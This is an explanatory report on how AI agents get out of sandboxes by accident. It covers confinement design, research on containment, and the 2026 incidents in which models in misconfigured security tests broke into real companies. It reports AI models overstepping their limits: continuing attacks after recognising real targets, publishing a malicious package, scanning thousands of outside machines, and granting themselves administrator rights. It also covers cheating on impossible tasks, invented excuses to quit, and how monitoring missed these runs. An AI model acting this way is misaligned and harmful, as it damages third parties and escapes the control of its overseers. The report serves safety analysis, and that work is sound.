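# How AI systems get out of confinement by accident

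## What confines an AI agent, and what counts as an accidental failure

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, over many steps, to work on a task that a person has set. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for someone to read, an agent can also run programs, edit files, open web pages and log in to other computers. Developers therefore place technical limits, called its confinement, on what it can read, run, change and contact. An accidental confinement failure happens when an agent acts beyond its intended boundary because of a fault that nobody introduced for that purpose. The fault may be a wrong setting, a software bug, a task with a broken part, or a tool that does more than its owner assumed.

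In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its own confinement software. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the main concern at the time was that agents would accidentally damage infrastructure. Defences against models that might attack their own confinement were still a matter for research.

### The path of a single command

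The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Software called the harness passes the model its task, picks out the requests for tools in its output, runs those tool calls and ends the run. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and its record is the transcript. Tools are the operations the model can request, such as running a command or fetching a web page. Commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and network rules govern egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. A monitor, which may be a person, a program or a second model, watches the run or reads the transcript afterwards.

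Suppose an agent is repairing a Python program and needs a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The model writes a request to run the install command. The command has not run yet, and the only check so far is the model's training, which may lead it to decline a harmful step. *How we contain Claude across products*, by engineers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that defences at this layer shape what an agent tends to do but put no hard limit on what it can do.

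The harness then checks whether the task allows that tool and whether the command needs approval. Human approval is a weaker check than it sounds. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and they paid less attention as they saw more of them. An automated reviewer that Anthropic added later catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run.

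If the request passes, the harness sends the command into the sandbox. Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, issues every command from outside the sandbox. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's platform, where one production unit serves about three million sandboxes a day. An identity service authorises each new sandbox, and a gateway is the only permitted route between the trusted servers and the sandboxes. Inside a sandbox, access rules determine which files and internal connections a command may use, even when the agent's processes have administrator rights.

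When the install command tries to reach PyPI, the network rules determine whether it can connect. A sample DeepSeek configuration allows PyPI and refuses NPM, the equivalent registry for JavaScript. A filter on each sandbox compares the address, port and protocol of outgoing traffic with the permitted list. For Claude Code, Anthropic uses a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the domain name of each destination.

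The service that receives the request may also check credentials. PyPI provides public packages without them, but a company's private registry would require a key. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the agent's environment a limited token for that session. A proxy can inspect the service's reply before it enters the model's context, the text the model works from.

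No check on this path covers the whole action. The egress filter checks the destination and the remote service checks the key, but neither has any information about the task. A monitor with the full transcript comes closest, but strong isolation can interfere with it. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why their detection software could not monitor activity inside Cowork. The virtual machine that confined the agent also blocked the software, so administrators had to rely on event logs after the fact.

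### Containers, virtual machines and allowlists

A container gives a program its own files and a restricted view of the computer, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine and every other container on it. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so a program inside it must get through another layer to affect the host. This stronger boundary takes more memory and makes the virtual machine slower to start. One DeepSeek server can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines.

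An agent can crash the shared kernel without trying to damage the platform. Huang and colleagues report that one agent ran an ordinary text search from the top of the file system, which read a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent was supposed to send attack commands to a separate practice machine, but the commands ran in the agent's own container and crashed its kernel.

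Egress rules can block all outgoing traffic, allow all of it, or allow only traffic to certain destinations. An allowlist is the list of outside services that a sandbox may contact. It often restricts the sandbox tightly, but how tightly depends on everything the listed services can do.

### Tests that run with safeguards off

Confinement matters most in security testing. In a capture-the-flag test, the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The scenario is fictional, and the instructions don't specify a method. Designers commonly add realistic details because a test on an obviously fake target would reveal little about the agent's skill against a real one. Anthropic began such testing in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges.

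Models on general release come with monitoring and with classifiers, which are programs that detect and block misuse. Testers switch these off to measure what the underlying model can do, because a blocked attempt would look like a lack of ability. The model's own safety training may stay in place, as it did in the tests that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The company writes that running without the release safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". That condition failed in 2026, when test machines had live internet access by mistake.

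### Confinement in the research literature

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) named the problem and imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The service might write the data to a file that its owner can read, encode it in the bill, or vary its load on the machine so that another program could read the signal from changes in speed. Lampson sorted such leaks into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information.

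Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. He judged this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposed a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. The rule closely fits AI agents, which call programs such as package proxies and web-reading tools. If the owner has neither confined such a program nor found good reason to trust it, the agent's confinement is incomplete. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

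Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the idea to advanced AI, defining an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposing a protocol for a more secure environment. Later papers mostly considered an AI that tries to escape. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, started from the theory that an advanced system with almost any goal will also seek self-preservation and resources, which would give it a motive to falsify tests and hack other computers. They graded containment by how much it burdens the researcher. Heavy containment might limit the system to a few yes-or-no answers, and medium containment might add constant outside supervision. Light containment covers virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, including the arrangements described above.

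Human error is a minor part of this account. A figure caption in the guidelines reads "User error can negate most defenses", and the text warns that a researcher may break something critical to security to get around an inconvenient limit. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier and shorter version of the same work, names "accidents and defects" as a source of risk before turning to systems that tamper with their tests. Babcock and colleagues also mention people opening a container by accident, but as something that an AI might cause through manipulation and that nobody had yet explored.

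*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) made the more radical argument that containment is impossible in principle. The proof assumes that some procedure could tell, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program, one could then build a new one that first runs the original and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when the original finishes, so the procedure would also reveal whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do that.

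*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), rightly argues that the theorem leaves room for practical safety work. The theorem concerns a controller that must stop every harmful program and let every harmless one proceed. A sandbox with no network connection doesn't have to tell them apart, because it keeps both off the network. The accidents of 2026 happened simply because people believed that a limit was in force when it was not.

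One paper from these years, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), did treat AI failures chiefly as accidents. It reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database and found some degree of malicious intent in only 8. The database covered AI failures of all kinds, so the count is only weak evidence about confinement, but it suggests that the literature on escape had come to pay too little attention to accidents.

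### Missing, too wide, or defeated

News reports tend to call any breach an escape. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) criticises a summary of one 2026 incident for using the phrase "escaped virtual containment" to cover several distinct boundary failures. Three situations need separate names.

A boundary can be missing by mistake. For example, a sandbox may have a route to the internet when people believe it has none. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the machines in Anthropic's security tests and a misconfigured sandbox at Meta that let an internal model reach the internet.

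A boundary can also work exactly as configured and still permit more than its owners realize. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own web address because the product cannot function without it. An outsider reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload the user's other files to a stranger's account at that address. The filter checked the destination and let the files through. "The sandbox worked perfectly", Anthropic wrote, even though the data got out. The company now treats each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", a permission to use every function the destination offers. The reported route needs an attacker, so using it would not be an accident. But the extra access was granted by accident, and an agent on an innocent task could have used it too.

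AISI cut off an agent called OpenClaw from all outside networks, apart from internal relays to language models, and prompted it to learn what it could about its surroundings. Network settings and security certificates inside the sandbox contained the institute's name. The agent identified the organisation, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the cloud set-up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes that operators may grant a system broad access because it makes the system more useful, so containment can fail without any technical escape.

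*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes the policy's author is honest, and none addresses mistakes in writing the policy.

The remaining situation is an escape, in which an agent defeats a barrier that was in place, for example by exploiting a software flaw. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) compares that case with Anthropic's. Models under test reached the internet in both cases, but OpenAI's models went through a flaw in a proxy, while Anthropic's used a connection that was already open. This report is about missing and overly wide boundaries, and it discusses escapes for contrast.

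The definition is awkward because an opening can be accidental while everything the agent does after finding it is purposeful. An agent in a capture-the-flag test that comes upon an open connection may search for a target, choose one and break in, all to get the flag. Anthropic said its own models acted under a false belief, since the instructions had ruled out internet access, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. It conceded that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. The model's share of the blame remained in dispute, and Anthropic itself returned to the question in September 2026.

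"Accidental" has to describe the opening an agent uses, whatever the agent's purpose. Some of DeepSeek's agents deliberately used permitted package services to fetch existing solutions to the problems they were supposed to solve. They broke no barrier, so this is a case of a boundary drawn too wide. Anthropic has also seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, which counts as an escape even if the aim is harmless.

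An agent can exceed its scope, meaning the systems and actions that its task permits, without leaving its sandbox. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents under realistic instructions took benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1%.

### Latent faults and cascades

Accidental openings often go unnoticed for months. A latent fault has no visible effect until another event makes it matter. A cascade is a chain of faults in which each one creates the conditions for the next to do harm.

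In an invented case, a hotel chain tests an agent that removes duplicate entries from a practice copy of its bookings. In March an engineer opens the sandbox's network to install an update and forgets to close it. Every test for the next three months goes well, because the practice database is inside the sandbox and the agent has no reason to look further. In June the practice database fails to start. The agent searches its settings file for another address, finds one for the live database, and logs in with a password that somebody left in the file a year earlier. It then deletes several hundred real bookings.

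The open network and the old password were latent faults. The database failure was routine, and without those faults it would have produced an error message. The agent did its assigned job on the wrong data.

Williams and Yampolskiy draw on older theories of industrial accidents to explain such chains. Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part passes quickly to the next. In the "Swiss cheese" model, each safeguard is a slice with holes that move over time, and an accident happens when the holes line up. One objection to the model is that the holes may not line up until long after the system's working life has ended. This objection is more reassuring for a single plant than for a platform that starts three million sandboxes a day, where a one-in-a-million coincidence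 would occur about three times daily.

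## Security tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

From January to July 2026, and perhaps for longer, an unnoticed fault left some machines in Irregular's security exercises connected to the internet. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, tests AI models for their developers before release. The developers believed the exercises were offline, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told the same in their instructions. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used the connection to break into real organisations.

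The supplier, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company's own account of the affair, describes a typical job as involving thousands of simulated attacks by the model awaiting release and at least one other for comparison, with results due in 48 to 72 hours.

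### A false statement in the prompt

In each exercise, Anthropic stated in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Anthropic gives two explanations for why this was untrue: a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration" of the test machines. These are different faults, because a misunderstanding can arise even when every machine is set up as its owner wanted, if the customer expects something else.

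Irregular's account fits either a wrong setting or a deliberate choice. The company argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet, and it promises a clearer process for agreeing on each exercise's set-up with customers. Anthropic, however, reports that neither company knew about the open connection until late July, which points more towards a wrong setting. Neither company identifies the setting or the people responsible for it in its account.

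Another weakness of the prompt was that the words "no internet access" described the environment but did not forbid anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. Irregular notes that in one exercise the instructions included the target's name and its addresses on the internal network. The model therefore knew where to start, but the instructions did not restrict it to that target.

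The false statement also made real systems harder to recognise. A model that is told it has no internet access and then gets a reply from a website can conclude either that the prompt is wrong or that the website is part of the exercise. The second conclusion is plausible because such exercises are designed to be realistic. Anthropic accepts that Claude might have behaved differently around real systems if it had been told that the internet was available.

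### A fictional company with a real website

Irregular built one exercise around a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive data from a live production database. The model had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. All of this was supposed to happen on a simulated network.

Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that such names do not overlap with existing companies or websites, but this one matched a real site's domain. Irregular says that the site was not widely known and that the initial review missed the connection.

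Irregular also concludes that a name can become unsafe after the review because new domains appear constantly. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised this reasoning in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He says Irregular blames human oversight, the site's obscurity and bad timing, when only one of these can be the actual cause. Oversight and obscurity seem compatible, since a hasty check is most likely to miss an obscure site. Timing is a separate explanation, and it affects whether Irregular's proposed remedy would work. Repeating the check before every run helps if the site is newer than the exercise, but the check could miss the site again if it was there all along.

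In this case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of the fictional company's chat application. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the practice system for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found the real website. Over roughly the next 150 actions, it downloaded users' email addresses, read user data and chat histories, found more credentials and deleted a user account. It lost access when the site's servers stopped responding.

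Three other runs of the exercise reached the same company. Across the four runs, the model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact among the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the site was real, but continued the attack. It assumed that the site was part of the exercise because the site had the right name and the exercise network could reach it.

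The faults came in this order:

1. Irregular chose a name that matched a real website, and its check missed the match.
2. The exercise had an internet connection that neither company knew about.
3. The prompt denied that the connection existed and set no limit on the search for the flag.
4. The model failed against the practice system and widened its search.
5. The real website lacked several common protections, so basic techniques were enough to get in.
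6. The model carried on after recognising a real company, and no monitor stopped the run.

Closing the network would certainly have prevented this sequence of events. A different name would have spared this company, but another might have been attacked instead, because a model in a separate exercise attacked organisations whose names had nothing to do with its task. A clear statement of scope would probably have worked too. Anthropic thinks Claude would likely have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in and out of bounds.

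### A package name that nobody had claimed

Claude Mythos 5 received an exercise about another fictional company. Early in the run, it found credentials that gave it a route to the real internet. It also found a document with instructions for the company's new developers to install a Python package from PyPI. The package did not exist on the real PyPI, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the fictional company's computers to install it.

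Unlike the name of Irregular's invented company, which somebody already used, the invented package's name was still free for anyone to register. Anthropic finds it plausible that the exercise's designers intended this solution, but is not sure. If they did, the exercise needed a simulated registry that could receive the package.

PyPI's sign-up controls delayed the model, which took about 1,300 actions to get from deciding to publish the package to publishing it. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried and failed to buy a phone number to get the email address. Early in the run, the model had written that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was in fact the correct year.

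The package was online for less than an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check for malware. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

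The scanner therefore had a confinement failure of its own. It was meant to run suspicious code safely, but code inside it could obtain credentials that worked on a live system. The security company became a victim even though it had no connection to the exercise. When the model published the package, it did not know the company existed.

The faults, in order, were credentials that gave access to the internet, a task document that pointed to an unclaimed public package name, a prompt that misdescribed the network, a long run without intervention, and a scanner that exposed its keys. A closed network would have kept the whole plan inside the exercise. Irregular could also have easily blocked this particular plan by registering the package name, though the model could still have tried something else.

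Live monitoring had an unusually good chance of stopping this sequence of events. At almost any point during those 1,300 actions, a person reading the log would have found a model trying to open accounts with outside services during a supposedly offline test. Anthropic writes that a human participant would probably have realized from the effort involved that this was no longer just an exercise.

### A target that switched itself off

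The third disclosure concerned a research model that Anthropic used internally. The model reached its practice targets through a gateway, and the targets had the open internet connection. Its assigned target machine had a 24-hour time limit and shut down on schedule while the model was still working on it. Runs in Anthropic's incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The model reached the public internet while looking for the missing machine. It tested at length whether this internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets, looking for alternatives. Some had network addresses close to the old target's but belonged to unrelated organisations. The model mistook these for practice machines set up for other contestants.

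The model broke into one neighbouring system using basic, well-known techniques, downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. A few hundred actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped. Anthropic first reported that the model had entered several neighbouring systems, but corrected the number to one on 10 September.

As in the other cases, there was an open connection and a false prompt, but here a routine timer triggered the events. After the timer ran out, the task could not be solved inside the exercise, and the model had no approved way to report this and finish. Its mistaken conclusion about the replica then removed its last reason for caution.

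A longer time limit would have prevented the first event in this sequence, although the connection would have stayed open for the next run. Letting the model give up would probably also have worked. When Anthropic later replayed the run with that option, the model always abandoned the task within four turns of finding its target gone. An unreachable target and a failed attempt to quit had already led to a break-in during another Irregular exercise in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. As with the other incidents, isolating the machines from the internet would have prevented the harm whatever the model concluded.

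### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case. OpenAI (2026) reported that the fictional target's name had again matched a real domain. OpenAI's model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it. Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's data, but its audit was still in progress.

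OpenAI published its own case, but Meta's came out through the press. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited people familiar with the matter who said Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed to reporters that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. CTV News reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Meta promised a full retrospective in a statement to Fortune (2026).

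Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* reports that Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. This suggests that the two cases shared a network fault, but it does not show that Meta's model attacked the same website or took the same steps.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, one company shared its name with the fictional target, and the model guessed a password to get in. In the other two cases, the model searched the web for the fictional company's name and found public repositories containing credentials for companies with different names, which it used to enter their systems. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity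 test gone awry*, wrote that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the systems it entered.

| Developer | When the incidents happened | When the developer learned of them | When they became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April, with an earlier case in January | 23–24 July; August for the January case | 30 July; 9 September for the January case |
| OpenAI | No date published | 29 July | 4 August |
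| Meta | No date published | Late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |

Google waited the longest to disclose its incident. Willison (2026) noted in a running log of such incidents that the company knew in July but disclosed nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google explained, in The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, that the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. It compared the process to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Google had informed the three companies and federal authorities but did not name the companies or the version of Gemini.

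The comparison with a bug bounty is weak because a company that offers a bounty invites people to test its systems and sets rules for them, and these three companies had not invited anyone. Stopping limited the harm and was better than what Opus 4.7 did, which was to continue. But by Google's own account, the model stopped only after it had gained access.

Some reports still called these cases escapes. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) did so even though it attributed the incident to a misconfiguration. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

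### One supplier and four developers

In engineering, a common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several safeguards, or several organisations' safeguards, at once. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google are competitors with separate models and security teams, but for these tests they all depended on a boundary that Irregular had set up.

Irregular also used the same material with more than one customer. It reports that the name collision involved "a few" of them and that different models targeted the real domain. Reuse makes sense when results are due within three days and allows a fair comparison between models, but it also puts the same unsafe name and open connection into each customer's tests. As a result, models from more than one developer attacked the same little-known website. Opus 4.7 found suspicious accounts inside the real company's system, including one with "ctf" in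 its address. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left these accounts behind.

The developers' protections did little to compensate. Anthropic ran these tests without its release safeguards, and OpenAI also described configurations with reduced ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that layer failed at Irregular, the only protection left was the models' own judgement.

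Irregular argued that the public disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because the problem came from a single exercise scenario. Woodward replied that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one. Anthropic's July report supports him, since its three incidents took place in three different scenarios and only one involved the colliding company name. All three involved the open network. Irregular's description may fit the name collisions at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does not fit the PyPI package or the research model's scan.

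The number of incidents also remained unclear. The Record criticised Irregular for using terms such as "several" and "a handful" instead of giving a total. Irregular said it had waited to publish its account until all relevant customers had commented publicly. When it published in August, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had commented, and Google's case did not become public for several more weeks.

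### Why nobody noticed for months

The failures were rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found six that had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The failures tended to occur late, often after hundreds of turns. A short trial of the exercise would probably have shown a model working on the practice target as intended, even though it could reach the internet.

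A test's score would not have shown that a model had reached the internet, because a model that did so and failed to find the flag would get the same score as one that stayed inside the exercise and failed.

Irregular says there was no alarm because its logs are full of attacks by design. Ordinary security monitors flag behaviour that looks like hacking, and in these exercises nearly everything does. To detect a real problem, a monitor must be able to distinguish targets that belong to the exercise from those that don't. Justin Elze, chief technology officer at the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing" and that Irregular should have solved the problem before it offered such tests.

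Elze's criticism seems fair, because at least one useful check did not require anyone to judge the attacks. In an offline exercise, any successful connection to a public internet address is a fault, whatever the model does with it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand, or reviewing the network logs more thoroughly, could have revealed the problem sooner. The check works only if both companies agree that the exercise is offline. If Irregular's staff thought that some internet access was normal, the original misunderstanding might also have kept them from seeing outside traffic as a problem.

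Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally used automated reviews to check only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its security work that spring had concentrated on its own systems, and the company later wrote that it had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. PyPI's systems removed the malicious package, but the test environment stayed online.

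Anthropic discovered the incidents after an unrelated failure at OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By 24 July it had identified the three incidents, although some of the evidence had been in its records since April. The search missed the January case.

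## A test that could be neither finished nor abandoned

The earliest known incident in Irregular's exercises, from January 2026, is also the clearest documented cascade. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (a version saved during training) was working on a capture-the-flag exercise when it gave its target machine a network address that another machine was already using. When two machines share an address, messages can go to the wrong one or get lost. The target became unreachable, which made the exercise impossible. Anthropic calls this an accident and does not explain why the model was changing addresses.

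The model recognised the problem and tried to end the run, but the command for doing so failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. After trying other permitted ways to reach the target, the model explored its surroundings and found the same open route to the internet that Anthropic's research model found months later. It got into a third party's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make entry easier, and read one person's personal information.

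The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. The session ended only when the model had used up its token budget, a cap on how much text it may process. The word "rogue" in SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* poorly describes a model that tried eight times to stop.

### The chain, fault by fault

| No. | Fault | Who or what introduced it | Latent? | What would have stopped the chain there |
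|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target shared an address with another machine | The model, by accident | No, it broke the task at once | An address that the agent could not change, or a target that reset itself |
| 2 | The abort command did not work | A misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness | Yes, until the model first used it | A trial of the command before the test |
| 3 | Nobody stepped in after the failed attempts to give up | Anthropic, which mostly reviewed transcripts afterwards | Yes, until a run needed help | An alert or automatic halt after the first failed attempt |
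| 4 | The exercise had a route to the internet | A fault in Irregular's environment that neither company knew about | Yes, until the model searched beyond its target | A block on outgoing traffic |
| 5 | The prompt did not limit where the model could look | Anthropic | Yes, while the target was within reach | A list of permitted systems |
| 6 | A third party's machine was open to entry and held a readable password | Presumably the machine's owner | Yes, until an intruder arrived | Stronger access controls and no password in a file |

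All of these faults except the address conflict existed before the model first acted, and they belonged to different organisations. Irregular could have inspected its network without learning that Anthropic's abort command was broken, and neither company controlled a stranger's password file.

Blocking outgoing traffic would have protected the third party most reliably, but there is unusually direct evidence that a working abort command would have protected it too. The model had already issued the command, so a working harness would have ended the run before the model looked outside the exercise. Researchers have to run experiments or guess to judge whether a clearer prompt would have changed a model's behaviour.

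The January run fits Anthropic's July description of an operational failure better than the other three incidents do, because this time the harness itself malfunctioned.

The failed command was also a missed warning, because a run that continues after its agent has called for an abort is almost certainly faulty. A program could check for such runs without judging whether the agent's hacking was legitimate. Anthropic's July search instead used an AI agent to look for signs of internet access, and it missed a whole set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

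### Why a broken task weakens confinement

Neither the address conflict nor the broken command gave the agent a way out of the exercise. On a closed network, they would only have wasted some of Anthropic's computing time and spoiled one result. One could fairly object that they are faults in the test rather than in its confinement, since a boundary should hold whatever the agent does.

That does not settle the matter, because boundaries can have unknown holes, and an agent is more likely to find one the longer and more widely it searches. A working task keeps the search near the target and ends it when the agent finds the flag. Once the target is gone, any remaining leads are elsewhere. A stop command also limits the search, by giving the agent a permitted option when no other permitted action can help. In January, both limits failed in the same run.

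In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured how agents react to ordinary errors. They gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file or fetching a document from a researcher's website, and introduced harmless errors such as missing files, dead links and denied permissions. Nobody attacked or misled the agents. Of 2,000 runs with errors, 1,297 (64.9%) included at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity. In half of those runs, the agent did not tell the user about the unsafe behaviour.

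One scenario closely resembles cases where the boundary is drawn too wide. The agent had to summarise a file it lacked permission to read, on a machine where it could take administrator rights without a password. OpenAI's GPT-5, running in a harness called Magentic-One, gave itself those rights in 14 of 18 runs.

In an early trial, an agent went further than the researchers had planned. After reaching a dead link on a researcher's website, it searched the researcher's public code repositories and read every text file it found. One file contained a well-known AI safety benchmark, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. The OpenAI account behind the agent was blocked, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

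The 64.9% figure counts misleading reports and emails to outsiders as well as confinement failures. Language models did the grading, and several of the agents had full access to the file system from the start. Still, the study supports the link between a broken task and a wider search. The researchers compared the same agents with and without errors and found that exploration in response to errors was associated with unsafe behaviour.

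### What a working stop command can do

An agent has to recognise that a task is impossible before it can sensibly give up. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 1,036 impossible tasks by removing the tools that every successful solution had used. They told nine models to judge each task before starting and to send a stop signal if it could not be done. The best model still went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks on average, and the worst with 73.9%. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint did better in January, when it recognised that its task had become impossible.

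Some models cheat much less when they can stop and ask for help. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. In one version, a model that found an error in the task could end the run immediately by submitting a set phrase asking for human help. On one set of tasks, this option cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3 model. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

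The instructions that come with the option to quit matter too. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 144 risky scenarios with simulated tools. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them when they had to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.03. The researchers suggest that models have a "compulsion to act" that permission to quit does not overcome on its own.

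An agent may also be harder to stop once it has started on another route, although the evidence comes from a single transcript. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a stop command and promised no penalty for a justified exit. The model always quit soon after its target disappeared. When the replay started later, after the model had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

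Testers have reason to be cautious about offering an exit, because a model that abandons a hard but solvable exercise will look less capable than it is. Zhong and colleagues found that offering one reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks only slightly. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5 invented excuses to give up during training, and these accounted for 18.6% of the training episodes the company flagged for biased reasoning. If testers require a reason for each exit, as Anthropic did in its replay, a reviewer can at least check that reason.

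Anthropic also trains models on deliberately impossible tasks, and rewards them only if they accept failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. More of this training would not have helped in the January run, because the model did try to stop and the harness failed to carry out the command.

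### What the model wrote about its targets

After the abort failed, the model showed little concern about whose machines it was entering. According to Anthropic, 87% of the model's thinking blocks, the passages of reasoning between actions, described the targets as part of the exercise. Only 1% mentioned that a target might belong to an unrelated third party, and none expressed doubt that the model had permission to attack.

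The model's doubts all came at action 904, when it wrote that the machines it had found were probably not part of its challenge and might be random cloud computers. Hundreds of actions later, it noticed that a group of machines had started at the same time and took this as a sign that somebody had set them up for the exercise.

Unlike Mythos 5 and the research model, the checkpoint never described its surroundings as a simulation. Its mistake was closer to that of Opus 4.7, which treated a real company as a legitimate target.

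Anthropic also inserted questions at various points in the transcript and sampled the model's answers. When asked what it was attacking, the model answered that the systems had been built for the exercise 79% of the time, and that they belonged to a real third party working with the organisers 21% of the time. It never chose an unrelated third party as the most likely answer, and it always claimed to have authorisation.

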